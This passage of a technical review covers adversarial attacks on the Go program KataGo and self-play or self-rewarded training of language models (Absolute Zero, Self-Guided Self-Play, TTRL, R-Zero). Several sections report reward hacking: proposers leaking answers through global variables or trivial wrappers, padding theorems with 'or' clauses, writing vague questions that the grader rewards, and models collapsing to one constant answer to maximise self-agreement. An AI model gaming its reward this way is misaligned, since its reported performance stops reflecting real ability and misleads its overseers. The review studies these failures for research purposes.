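Each row involves a different attacker, so the table can't rank the defences. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by Tseng's team, reports that the attacker in the second row won only 27% of games at 65,536 visits.

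The December 2023 network also had an unrelated blind spot. Another attacker won 91% of its games at 512 visits by getting KataGo to give away two stones for nothing. The trick depends on a rule against repeating an earlier board position. A KataGo developer, commenting on *Beyond the Board*, said that this rule changes the correct move in only a tiny fraction of positions, and that the network's predictions in these positions did not vary with the rule. Extra search fixes this error more easily because the loss follows within two or three moves.

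The last row of the table comes from a more systematic defence. Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training the attacker against the latest KataGo. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against the attacker and the rest against itself. After nine rounds it beat all eight earlier attackers, but the ninth still won 42% of its games. The researchers also trained a new attacker that had not trained against any of the intermediate versions, using less than 5% of the computing used to train the defended network. It won 81% of its games at 512 visits.

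The attackers in rounds five, six and eight did rather badly, which looked like progress for the defence. But the ninth attacker also beat those older defenders, so the earlier attackers had probably got stuck in poor strategies. This is the same exploration problem, now affecting the opponent that was meant to expose weaknesses.

All the attackers in the nine rounds used some form of ring, and people find the variants about equally easy to defend against. The network learned each variant without learning the general idea. Wu says in the Go Magic interview that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to misjudge. But he says the weakness is "still unsolved" as a research problem, because there are too many combinations of details to cover by adding examples.

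KataGo has since released transformer networks, and AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* reports fewer misreadings in complicated fights. However, that report is about everyday analysis, which AI Sensei sells, and the vision transformer result is a reason not to assume that the new design removes the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suggest methods such as PSRO or DeepNash's, which might find such attacks during training.

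### Telling progress from its appearance

The usual first check on a self-play run is a round-robin, in which every stored version plays every other. It reveals cycles and forgetting, especially if researchers look at each version's lowest win rate against any earlier one, as the AlphaStar team did. But it cannot reveal a weakness that all the versions share, and OpenAI Five's matches against its own reference agents have the same limitation.

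Suppose a run has stored three versions, and the researchers add an ordinary amateur and a newly trained attacker to the pool. Each entry is the row player's win rate in percent.

| | V1 | V2 | V3 | Amateur | Attacker | Average | Lowest | Against equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | – | 45 | 40 | 80 | 40 | 51.3 | 40 | 50 |
| Version 2 | 55 | – | 45 | 85 | 25 | 52.5 | 25 | 48.3 |
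| Version 3 | 60 | 55 | – | 90 | 10 | 53.8 | 10 | 46.7 |
| Amateur | 20 | 15 | 10 | – | 100 | 36.3 | 10 | 50 |
| Attacker | 60 | 75 | 90 | 0 | – | 56.3 | 0 | 50 |

The lowest win rate falls from 40% to 25% to 10% across the versions, but the average win rate rises with or without the attacker. Each version beats all the earlier ones, and the averages without the attacker are 55%, 62% and 68%. With the attacker included, Elo ratings fitted to the table rise by about 7 points per version.

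The attacker also has the top Elo rating, although it loses every game to the amateur. Adding an identical second amateur would distort the ratings, as an extra copy of scissors does in rock-paper-scissors, and drop the attacker to fourth place with an average of 45%.

*Nash averaging*, which David Balduzzi and other DeepMind researchers proposed in 2018, avoids that problem. It computes the same maximum-entropy equilibrium as Nash clustering, but uses it to score each player. Here the equilibrium is a mixture of 56% version 1, 11% amateur and 33% attacker. Against this mixture, version 2 scores 48.3% and version 3 scores 46.7%, so the apparent progress becomes a decline. Adding a copy of the amateur would not change these scores, because the two copies would share the amateur's 11%. Balduzzi and colleagues later proved that adding a copy of an agent leaves the set of available mixtures unchanged.

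The method can't show whether version 1 is better than the amateur, because every player in the mixture scores 50%. It also depends on someone having found the attacker. Without the attacker in the pool, version 3 beats everyone else, makes up the whole equilibrium and looks like the best player.

Researchers therefore also need to train a new opponent against the frozen agent. The opponent's average winnings give a lower bound on the agent's exploitability, which is the most any opponent could win from it on average. Timbers and colleagues checked how close this bound is to the true value in Leduc poker, where exploitability can be computed exactly. A network trained with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm had an exploitability of 2.39 points a game, slightly worse than a player choosing moves at random. Their trained opponent won 2.23 points a game from it, or 93% of the maximum.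 A near-equilibrium program won only 0.72, so judging the network by its losses to a very strong player would greatly underestimate its exploitability.

In larger games the bound can be much looser. The attempt to beat the later chess networks failed, but those networks were surely beatable, since they could not beat the stronger settings of Stockfish. *MADRID*, a method described in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), searches directly for situations in which an agent performs badly, without training an opponent. It is faster and works with any kind of agent, but finding a bad situation does not show that an opponent could bring it about.

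Timbers and colleagues point out a further drawback of exploitability in games like chess and Go. If a program always plays the same way, a single winning line against it makes it as exploitable as a program that always resigns. They suggest also measuring how much training an opponent needs to find a win. On that measure, the nine rounds of defence look poor at low search and much better at high search. At 256 visits, the fresh attacker won over 60% of its games after about 500 GPU-days of training, less than the original attacker needed to learn to beat the undefended network. At 4,096 visits, it won only 4% after about 1,400 GPU-days.

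## Language models that set their own problems and have the answers checked

KataGo misjudged rings of stones because its self-play games almost never contained them. In Go, self-play at least stays within legal positions from games played to win. A language model that writes its own problems has no such limit, so it trains only on the kinds of problems it tends to write. An external checker can verify the answers, but something else has to keep the problems useful.

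The anchor takes three main forms. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. An interpreter runs a program and returns its actual output. For factual questions, the anchor is a collection of documents, which is weaker because a language model usually has to judge whether an answer agrees with them.

### What the proposer earns

The solver usually gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, while the proposer's reward depends on how often the solver succeeds. Many of these systems compare the reward for each attempt with the average for all attempts at the same problem. If the attempts all fail or all succeed, every reward equals the average and the solver learns nothing from that problem. The same happens to a game player whose opponent always wins or always loses.

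The usual remedy is an *intermediate-difficulty reward*, which pays the proposer only for problems that the solver solves some but not all of the time. In Absolute Zero, if s is the share of attempts that succeed, the proposer earns

$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Zhao and colleagues describe this as favouring moderate difficulty, but the formula pays most for the hardest problem that the solver manages to solve at all. With eight attempts, one success earns the proposer 0.875 and four successes earn 0.5. Chance pulls the optimum back somewhat, because the solver often fails all eight attempts at a very hard problem. A problem that the solver gets right with probability p earns on average

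$$(1-p) - (1-p)^8$$

which is highest when p is about 26%. With 64 attempts, the peak moves to about 6%.

Under Absolute Zero's rule, the proposer's and solver's rewards add up to 1 for any problem that the solver solves at least once, so the two roles compete over difficulty. But neither role earns anything from a problem that the solver never solves, so the proposer's reward depends on the solver succeeding at least once, whereas in a zero-sum contest the proposer's best problem would be an impossible one. Both rewards also train the same model.

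The guarantee that an equilibrium strategy never loses on average has no useful counterpart here, because a proposer and a solver could settle into an equilibrium where the problems are ideally difficult but teach nothing of value. According to Bailey and colleagues, most earlier systems, including some that lack an external checker, such as R-Zero, reward the proposer based only on the solver's success rate, so the reward does not discourage this outcome.

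### Programs

The solver in Absolute Zero predicts a program's output, finds an input that produces a given output, or writes a program from examples of inputs and outputs. When it writes a program, it sees only half of the examples, so a program that only lists the visible cases fails. The run starts from one program, which returns its input unchanged.

Zhao and colleagues started with programming versions of Qwen2.5 with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. They tested the trained models on standard programming and mathematics benchmarks, which played no part in training.

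| Model | Average before | Average after | Gain in programming | Gain in mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 35.0 | 40.7 | 3.7 | 7.7 |
| 7B | 40.2 | 50.4 | 5.0 | 15.2 |
| 14B | 40.1 | 53.3 | 3.6 | 22.8 |

Most of the gain was in mathematics, although the models practised only on programs. The 3B model levelled off on tasks like the ones it practised, while the two larger models kept improving past 200 training steps.

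Training the proposer contributed little. When the researchers trained only the solver and just prompted the same model for problems, the average score for a general 7B model fell from 46.8 to 45.4. Normally the proposer sees a sample of its earlier programs and an instruction to write something different. Replacing that sample with a fixed prompt lowered the score by 3 points. Variety may therefore have mattered more than the reward for difficulty, although the published scores have no error estimates.

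The proposer also produced shortcuts. In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues asked it to build new programs out of earlier ones, which should have made the problems steadily harder. It often wrote a program that called an old one and returned the result unchanged. Other programs contained global variables that revealed the answer. When the researchers favoured recent programs in the proposer's prompt, they saw signs of collapse and settled on sampling the whole history evenly, as fictitious play does with opponents. The interpreter could run all these programs correctly, so it did not prevent these failures.

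Caroline Choi and colleagues applied self-play to repairing faulty code. Bailey and colleagues group this work with systems that base their generated problems on real data, which should limit how far a proposer can drift.

### Questions about documents

*Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) uses a zero-sum contest between a proposer and a solver to train a model to answer questions that take several searches. The proposer receives an answer, such as a person's name, from a fixed list. It searches for facts about that answer and writes a question that leads to it. Its reward is the share of the solver's attempts that fail.

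An unanswerable question would earn the proposer the full reward, so the researchers added a check. They give the solver every document the proposer found, take away its search tool, and keep the question only if the solver answers correctly. They also add unrelated documents to make the check more robust. The contest is therefore partly cooperative, because the proposer needs the solver to answer correctly when given the documents, but fail when it isn't.

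Lu and colleagues report gains on all their benchmarks, both for models new to search training and for models that already had some. In principle, vague questions can still pass the check. If a question has several correct answers and the proposer's documents mention only one, the solver will probably pass the check. But when the solver searches on its own, it may find a different correct answer. The grader, a language model, would mark that answer wrong because it does not match the listed answer, and the proposer would earn a reward for asking a vague question.

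*SearchMaster* (Tan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) points out that the success rate can also be a poor measure of how hard a question is. A proposer may read several documents and still write a question that one of them answers on its own. If the solver finds that document only half the time, the question looks as difficult as one that takes ten searches and is also solved half the time.

Tan and colleagues therefore measure difficulty by the number of different searches, h, in the successful attempt that needed the fewest. A question that the solver answers in some but not all of eight attempts earns the proposer

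$$0.2 + 0.8\,\min\!\left(\frac{h}{10},\,1\right)$$

before any penalties. A single successful shortcut is enough to lower the reward. The proposer must also spell out a chain of facts that runs across documents, and a frozen copy of the starting model rejects questions that it can answer without searching. Both roles lose reward for opening too many documents per search, because the model had drifted towards reopening pages it had already seen.

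The average score on six search benchmarks rose from 38.2% to 51.5% for a 9B model and from 51.3% to 62.5% for a 27B model. Training lasted only 20 rounds, probably too few to tell whether a proposer would eventually learn to write questions that are roundabout but not instructive.

### Theorems

Lean is the strictest of these anchors, and theorem proving has produced the best evidence about stalls. The standard way to train a prover without self-play is *expert iteration*, in which the model attempts many theorems and trains on the proofs that pass the checker. Progress slows once almost no attempt at the remaining theorems succeeds.

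*STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025) added a proposer that trains on its own earlier conjectures that the current prover could barely prove, so its conjectures should get harder as the prover improves. The system proved 28.5% of the statements in LeanWorkbook, a large collection of problems, compared with 13.1% for the best previous result from expert iteration.

The conjectures also degenerated. According to *LeanConjecturer* (2025), which describes another conjecture generator, they tended to concentrate on a few topics even when the starting statements were diverse, and the constantly changing training data made learning unstable. In *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, Chen and Li (2026) note that Dong and Ma filtered out inelegant, artificially complicated conjectures. Chen and Li add that the conjectures of Minimo, a system that learns mathematics from the axioms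 up, similarly became longer instead of deeper.

### Self-Guided Self-Play

Bailey and colleagues asked how many of a fixed set of hard theorems a system can prove if it trains for a very long time. They argue that earlier methods stall because the proposer gradually learns to hack its reward by writing needlessly complex problems. Their method, Self-Guided Self-Play, adds a third role, the *Guide*, which scores the quality of each new problem. The solver, the proposer and the Guide all start as copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model DeepSeek had already trained to write Lean proofs.

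The theorems came from a public collection that ranges from school to undergraduate mathematics. After removing those that existing provers found easy and those that seemed to be false, the researchers had 3,323 targets. Each round of training has four steps:

1. For every target that the solver has not yet proved, the proposer writes one related theorem, which should be easier and help with the target.
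2. The solver attempts every target and every new theorem eight times, and Lean checks the proofs.
3. The Guide rates each new theorem for its relevance to the target and its clarity.
4. The solver trains on its correct proofs of theorems that it proved in at most half of its attempts, and the proposer trains on its rewards.

The proposer's reward is the product R_solve × R_guide. R_solve is 1 − s, where s is again the solver's success rate, but it is zero if every attempt failed or if the theorem was among the easiest 30% in its batch. The Guide rates relevance from 0 to 5, the complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4, and redundancy as 1 if the theorem has unnecessary premises and 0 if not. These ratings combine into

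$$R_{\text{guide}} = \max\big(0,\ \text{relevance} + (2 - \text{complexity}) + (1 - \text{redundancy})\big)$$

except that a complexity of 3 or 4 makes R_guide zero.

Suppose a new theorem has a relevance of 4, a complexity of 1 and no redundant premises, so the Guide gives it 6. If the solver proves it in two of eight attempts, R_solve is 0.75 and the reward is 4.5. Another theorem has the same relevance but a complexity of 3, and the solver proves it in only one of eight attempts. Its R_solve is higher, at 0.875, but the Guide gives it 0. The system multiplies the two scores, so this theorem earns no reward even though its difficulty is ideal.

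The Guide does not change during training, so it cannot become more lenient. However, it depends more on human judgement than the name "self-guided" suggests. The researchers watched a long test run, looked for flaws in the generated problems and revised the Guide's instructions to penalise them.

To compare methods, Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of targets each method had proved so far and extrapolated it to unlimited training. The fitted limit for Self-Guided Self-Play was 67.1%, 7% higher than for plain reinforcement learning on the targets alone. Self-Guided Self-Play passed the fitted limit of plain reinforcement learning in fewer than 80 rounds and overtook Dong and Ma's method after about a million generated outputs.

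After 200 rounds, the 7B model had proved more of the targets than a 671B model from the same family proves with four attempts at each (pass@4). The comparison favors the small model, which had made well over a thousand attempts at every target and trained on the successful ones, and a single success was enough for a target to count. The result shows that long training on a fixed set of problems can make up for a large difference in model size on that set, but it doesn't show that the small model is better at proving new theorems.

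Plain reinforcement learning left 1,346 targets unproved after 4 million outputs. Self-Guided Self-Play proved nearly 10% of them in 8 million outputs. That is encouraging, but the comparison again favours self-play because it excludes every target the reinforcement learning run proved. A second reinforcement learning run might also have proved some of the 1,346.

### How the other versions stalled

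Bailey and colleagues also trained versions with one or more parts removed or changed:

| Version | The proposer's problems | Targets proved |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | Stay about as long and complex as the targets | Fitted limit of 67.1% |
| No Guide | Over 80% become "or" statements | Fitted limit of 65.5% |
| Frozen proposer, no Guide | Fewer and fewer are hard enough to be useful | Fewer than with a trained proposer, more than plain reinforcement learning |
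| No Guide and no targets in the prompt | Many are hard, but they do not help with the targets | No better than plain reinforcement learning |
| Solver trained with CISPO | Nearly all are always or never solved | Same as CISPO without a proposer |

Without the Guide, the proposer increasingly wrote theorems whose conclusions listed alternatives joined by "or", a form that fewer than 10% of the targets have. The conclusions also grew to nearly ten times the targets' average length. An "or" statement is true if any one of its alternatives is, so much of the difficulty may lie in finding a provable one among the others. These theorems suited the difficulty reward very well and gave the solver far more usable problems than it had under the full method, but it proved fewer targets.

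The gap between the two fitted limits is only 1.6 percentage points. Refitting the curve to random halves of the data shifts the limit by about 1.1 points, and that doesn't include variation between training runs. The full method was ahead throughout training, however, which strengthens the evidence that the Guide helps. Basing new problems on unsolved targets mattered more, since removing both the targets and the Guide eliminated the whole advantage over plain reinforcement learning.

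A frozen proposer cannot learn to hack its reward, but in Bailey and colleagues' experiments the solver soon mastered the kinds of problem the proposer wrote, and training gradually turned back into plain reinforcement learning. This seems to conflict with Absolute Zero, where leaving the proposer untrained lowered performance by only 1.4 points. One likely reason for the difference is that Absolute Zero used the same model as proposer and solver, so the proposer kept changing as the solver trained. Bailey and colleagues also ran their experiments for much longer, which gave the solver more time to master everything a frozen proposer could offer.

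Training with CISPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores each attempt against the others at the same problem, made the solver write nearly the same proof every time. Eight near-identical attempts usually all succeed or all fail, and the proposer then gets no reward. Ataraxos, the Stratego program, also stopped learning when it lost its randomness too early. Bailey and colleagues suggest similar remedies, either an entropy bonus or a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

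Lean checked the proofs in all of these runs, so grading errors cannot explain the differences. But even a perfect proof checker does not check whether a problem is worth solving. In chess this hardly matters, because the aim is to win games and every training game is practice at that. In mathematics, there are endlessly many statements that are true, moderately hard and pointless. Something else has to steer the proposer away from them, such as a list of targets or a judge of quality.

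### A map of theorems

Chen and Li give a theoretical account of when the supply of useful problems keeps growing. They treat every theorem as a point in a graph and link two theorems if any prover of the kind under study has success rates on them that differ by at most p/2. Here p is the success rate at which a prover counts as knowing a theorem.

The prover starts with a set of theorems and their proofs. Training gives it a success rate of at least p on all but a small fraction, ε, of them. The proposer then takes a random step from a known theorem to a linked one. The prover's success rate on this new theorem is usually at least p/2, so a few attempts should produce a proof. The new theorem joins the training set, and the process repeats. The proposer and prover cooperate rather than compete.

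How fast knowledge grows depends on how many links lead to new territory. Suppose that for any finite set of theorems, at least a share 1/κ of the links from its members lead outside the set. Chen and Li proved that, with high probability, the number of known theorems after t rounds is at least a constant times

$$\left(\frac{1-\varepsilon}{1-\frac{1}{2\kappa^2}}\right)^{2t}$$

If half of the links lead outside (κ = 2) and ε is 5%, this bound grows by about 18% a round. If ε is above 12.5%, the bound shrinks and no longer guarantees growth.

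The graph of real theorems may be less well connected. If it consists of dense clusters with few links between them, a random walk can spend a very long time in one cluster, where the theorems are all variations on a single idea. The number of known theorems then rises, but their range barely changes. The "or" statements are consistent with this, since each has many provable variants and few of them bring the solver closer to a target.

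Chen and Li therefore also count the theorems that lie within a few steps of a known one. To increase that number, their improved proposer tends to choose a mix of neighbours from which random walks lead to different parts of the graph. In an idealised graph with 1,000 theorems per cluster, where each theorem has one link to each of four other clusters, a random step leaves the cluster about 0.4% of the time, compared with about 80% for the improved proposer.

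The theory assumes that the proposer can find neighbours on which the prover does almost as well, which is much of what a real system would have to achieve. The proposer also ignores the current prover's strengths and cannot combine two theorems into a third. The paper contains no experiments, so it is more useful as an explanation of why a count of solved problems can mislead than as a forecast of exponential growth.

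### Evidence from small models

Most of this evidence comes from models with between 3 and 27 billion parameters. Bailey and colleagues trained only a 7B model, and Dong and Ma's prover was the same size. The 671B prover used for comparison is almost a hundred times larger.

Gains do not consistently increase or decrease with model size. Absolute Zero's gains grew from 3B to 14B, whereas SearchMaster gained 13.3 points at 9B and 11.3 at 27B, where its starting score was higher. Bailey and colleagues expect larger proposers to write better problems but have not tested this. A more capable proposer might also find flaws in the reward that a 7B model cannot, and a frozen Guide might miss them.

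The researchers think the Guide would have to learn before the method could solve the hardest problems. They suggest training it to recognise new theorems that quickly led to a proof of their target, which would tie its ratings to results that Lean has checked.

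## Rewards taken from the model's own answers

Lean can check a formal proof, but most mathematics problems are written in ordinary language, without a checker and often without an answer key. A model can still make its own label by answering a question many times and treating its most common answer as correct. Training on these labels often produces large gains at first, but with a large set of questions it can later erase those gains.

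### The vote as a label

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) is a 2025 method that trains a model on the unlabelled questions it is about to be tested on. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure in which the model writes N responses to a question and the most common final answer becomes the label. Responses with that answer earn a reward of 1, and all others earn 0. After one update, the new model generates responses, and their most common answer becomes the label.

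The hope is that correct responses agree with one another while mistakes scatter. But the reward depends only on agreement, and it is easy to work out what that does to a single question. Suppose an update maximises the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the current model. The best policy then multiplies the probability of each response by an exponential of its reward and rescales, much like the multiplicative weights rule for games. If the most common answer has probability p, its new probability is

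$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + (1-p)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Each update multiplies the odds of the most common answer by the same factor, whether or not that answer is correct, so its probability approaches 1. A real gradient step moves the probability in the same direction, but not as far. He et al. proved the convergence assuming that the same answer keeps winning the vote and that every update raises its probability.

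Take two questions. The model answers the first correctly 60% of the time. On the second, a single wrong answer has 50%, the right answer has 30% and various other answers share the rest. If each update doubles the odds of the winning answer, accuracy changes as follows:

| Updates | Question 1, correct | Question 2, favourite wrong answer | Question 2, correct | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
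| 0 | 60% | 50% | 30% | 45% |
| 1 | 75% | 67% | 20% | 47.5% |
| 2 | 86% | 80% | 12% | 49% |
| 4 | 96% | 94% | 3.5% | 49.8% |
| Limit | 100% | 100% | 0% | 50% |

The average rises throughout, even though the model gets worse at the second question. Eight attempts at that question would include a correct answer 94% of the time before training, but only 25% of the time after four updates. The limit of 50% is the accuracy of the original majority vote, so on this account training only teaches the model to produce in one attempt the answer it would previously have reached by voting.

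Taking more samples per vote helps on the first question but makes the wrong label more likely on the second. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits the error of a vote into two parts. One is sampling noise, which shrinks exponentially with the number of samples. The other arises when the model's most probable answer is wrong, and more samples cannot correct it. If all the mistakes on the first question are the same, a vote of 5 samples picks the wrong answer 32% of the time and a vote of 65 about 5% of the time. On the second question, the right answer outvotes the most common wrong one in about 23% of votes with 5 samples but only about 3% with 65.

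Wang and colleagues' method makes smaller updates on questions where the vote is split. It matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 comparisons. It targets only sampling noise, because it can't distinguish a wrong majority from a right one when both are confident.

### How training can beat the original vote

In practice, training can make a model more accurate than its original vote. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) reports that TTRL raised the accuracy of a 64-sample vote by Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, from 66.4% to 85.2% on the MATH-500 benchmark. After training, the model's average single response was also more accurate than the original vote.

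The derivation misses this because it treats each question separately, while a network uses the same parameters for all of them. He et al. trained a small Qwen model on six questions, one at a time, rewarding it for confident responses. The response with the highest reward was mostly wrong on all six. Yet after training, the model correctly answered two other questions it had previously got wrong.

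Wilson and colleagues offer an explanation for such transfer. Each training step adds up the updates from many questions, and they found that a question's own update accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. A single wrong label therefore does little harm, and wrong labels do serious harm only if their errors push the parameters in the same direction.

Random errors don't. If each 0-or-1 reward r flips with probability ε, its expected value becomes

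$$\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,r$$

Training compares each response's reward with the average reward for its question, so the constant cancels. The expected update keeps its direction, but its size is multiplied by 1 − 2ε.

The researchers checked this by comparing updates from faulty labels with updates from correct ones. A cosine of 1 means the two point in the same direction. Flipping 20% of the labels at random left the estimated cosine at 1, within error. Flipping 20% by a rule based on response length reduced it to 0.29, and flipping 31% this way reduced it to −0.13, so training would move away from correctness. The majority vote behaved like the random flips, with a cosine of about 1 in all five models tested, which included Meta's Llama models as well as Qwen.

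In a run on Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority vote was initially wrong on 66 of the hardest held-out questions. After 20 training steps, it was right on 13 of them, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. Training on correct labels still worked better. On all of MATH-500, the accuracy of a 64-sample vote rose from 74.7% to 84.5% with correct labels, but only to 77.2% with majority-vote labels. The gap was much smaller for single responses, which improved by 26 percentage points with correct labels and 24 with majority-vote labels.

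This is good evidence about early training, but 20 steps is very short. Wilson and colleagues also found that the errors from successive steps accumulated slightly faster than independent errors would. A small direction shared by these errors might matter a great deal after several hundred steps, even if it doesn't matter after 20.

### One answer to every question

Accuracy can collapse in longer runs. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using the most common answer among 32 responses to each question as the label, then tested it on separate competition problems. At its peak, the model was about twice as accurate as before training, and its early progress closely followed that of a run with correct labels. When the model trained on DAPO, a set of about 17,000 hard problems, accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps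 and then collapsed, while the run with correct labels kept improving.

The reward jumped just as accuracy fell. The collapsed model wrote essentially random text, then gave the same final answer to almost every question. Shafayat and colleagues point out that this maximizes the reward, since a model that always gives the same answer always agrees with itself.

*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned to answer "1" to nearly every question. Its reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, which is about the share of questions whose correct answer was 1.

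He and colleagues' theorem cannot describe this stage. If the same answer kept winning the vote on each question, accuracy would settle at the level of the original vote. For accuracy to reach 2.4%, the model must have abandoned correct majority answers as well as reinforcing wrong ones. Wilson and colleagues' account fits better, because every question in the batch reinforces the same error, a habit of answering "1".

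A collapsed model may keep much of its ability. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a collapsed Qwen2.5-3B correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. All its responses said 0, so it received the full reward. *Co-rewarding* (2025) found that models scored about the same on programming and general knowledge tests before and after this kind of collapse.

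### Rewards for confidence

A training system can reward the model for being sure of what it writes, instead of holding a vote. One version, *self-certainty*, measures how far each prediction of the next token (a word or piece of a word) is from treating all tokens as equally likely. Other versions reward low entropy or a high probability for the whole response.

These rewards also sharpen what the model already prefers. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 individual questions with an entropy-based reward, and whether its top answer was correct changed on only three. On DAPO they compared majority voting with four confidence rewards, and all five eventually failed:

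- Majority voting and self-certainty declined most slowly.
- Rewarding the probability of the whole response made responses too short, because every extra token multiplies in another number below 1.
- Both entropy rewards produced repetition, since a repeated phrase is easy to predict and lowers the average entropy.

Tuning changed when the collapse came. Even the most stable settings failed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

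Confidence rewards can be used where voting is awkward. In code, for example, counting identical answers does not work because two correct programs may look very different. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) tested four confidence rewards on programming and again found early gains, followed by a risk of reinforcing wrong solutions. The damage may also spread further than with voting. *Co-rewarding* found that collapse under confidence rewards hurt unrelated tasks, presumably because these rewards act on every token, not just the final answer.

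### Delaying the collapse

Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies, one of which was to stop training early. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on all their test sets, so a small labelled sample was enough to choose the stopping point. They used 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems. This works well, but it relies on answers from outside the model.

Their second remedy took all the labels from the original model, so the labels could not drift as the model trained. Training became more stable, and accuracy was comparable to the changing vote's. However, Wilson and colleagues found that labels from a frozen model were nearly as accurate as labels from the current one but gave much less of the correct update. Fixed labels therefore seem to make training more stable but somewhat reduce how much the model learns.

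The third remedy was to train only on the easiest third of the problems, which prevented the collapse for three passes through the data. The researchers could pick these problems without knowing the answers, by measuring how strongly the original model's responses agreed with one another. This method would favour the first question in the worked example over the second, but it would also admit any question on which the model was confidently wrong.

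Small sets of questions are safer too. He et al. found that runs on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable for 600 steps, while runs on 512 or more collapsed. Training on one set of 32 improved results on other tests even though the initial vote was wrong on almost all of its problems. Shafayat et al. suggest that on a small set the model soon gives the same answer each time it tries a question, so all responses earn the same reward and learning stops. This may be why test-time training, which often uses a few dozen questions, looks much safer than training on thousands.

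Newer methods change what the reward acts on. *Don't Peek at the Answer* leaves the final answer's tokens out of the update, so the reward cannot directly teach the model to write "1". With this change, accuracy stayed close to that of training with correct labels. In *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) reward responses whose intermediate steps already point towards their own final answer. On a Llama model, their method scored 51.2% on MATH-500, compared with 51.8% for training with correct labels. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes TTRL-Guard, a safeguard that intervenes when correct answers start to disappear from the vote, but notes that the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

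### Collapse with a correct grader

A model's performance can rise and then collapse even when the labels are correct. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained Qwen2.5 models on programming problems with an external grader that ran the code and rewarded only working programs. In one 200-step run, a 7B model's success rate rose from 25% to 81% within about 50 steps, then fell to near zero by the end. Lin argues that this happened because training narrowed the model around a few habits that had earned rewards and overwrote its more general programming ability.

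That curve comes from a single run. For the main comparison, Lin chained ten blocks of 20 steps, each starting from a checkpoint of the one before, and repeated most conditions with three to five random seeds. The basic learning rule was REINFORCE, which makes rewarded responses more likely. The interventions were:

- CARE, which reviews each block after it ends, can return to its best checkpoint and may shorten the next block.
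- Early stopping, which continues from the best checkpoint and sets the next block to end three steps after the point where the last one peaked.
- GRPO, a learning rule that scores each response relative to others for the same problem.

| Method | Final success rate, 3B | Final success rate, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE alone | 4.9% | 11.8% |
| REINFORCE with CARE | 9.5% | 13.8% |
| REINFORCE with early stopping | 8.2% | 22.2% |
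| GRPO alone | 6.8% | 20.7% |
| GRPO with CARE | 4.7% | 20.4% |
| GRPO with early stopping | Not tested | 17.0% |

CARE's advantage was statistically distinguishable from zero at 3B but not at 7B. Early stopping and GRPO looked much better at 7B, though the ranges across seeds are wide. When Lin combined early stopping with GRPO, two of three seeds did better than with GRPO alone, and the third fell to zero in the last block. None of the 7B averages exceeds the untrained model's 25%, so these methods limited the decline but produced no lasting gain.

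In a separate test with three 50-step blocks, penalising the model for moving away from a reference made things worse. Plain REINFORCE ended at 22%, a fixed penalty at 8% and a gradually increasing one at 0%. Lin suggests that the penalty kept the model in each new block close to the damaged model left by the previous one. A reference from before the damage might work better.

GRPO did not remove the decline within a block either. The average gap between a block's peak and its end was 17.6 percentage points with REINFORCE and 16.5 with GRPO. Part of that gap is probably noise, because the highest of 20 noisy measurements will usually exceed the last one even when nothing has changed. But noise cannot explain a fall from 81% to nearly zero.

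Lin's results suggest that the vote may not cause every collapse. It does seem to have caused the collapse in Shafayat and colleagues' experiment, because a model trained the same way with correct labels kept improving.

### R-Zero and the return of old problems

R-Zero removes the remaining outside input by having a proposer write the questions. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, describe its loop. The proposer trains against a frozen solver and then writes a new set of questions, on which the solver trains using its own majority answers as labels. If a share p of the solver's answers agree with the most common one, the proposer earns

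$$1 - 2\left|p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

minus a penalty for writing similar questions in the same batch. Unlike Absolute Zero's proposer reward, this one depends on agreement and not on checked answers, so it peaks where the vote is fairly unreliable. In the worked example, the second question would earn the proposer the full reward of 1 and the first only 0.8. The solver would then learn the wrong answer to the more highly rewarded question.

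R-Zero nevertheless produces real gains for a few rounds. Li and colleagues measured average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks for R-Zero and for their own modified version, R-Diverse:

| Model and method | Before training | After three rounds | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, R-Zero | 42.6% | 49.1% | 42.9% |
| 4B, R-Diverse | 42.6% | 50.7% | 52.6% |
| 8B, R-Zero | 49.2% | 54.7% | 53.1% |
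| 8B, R-Diverse | 49.2% | 55.4% | 56.5% |

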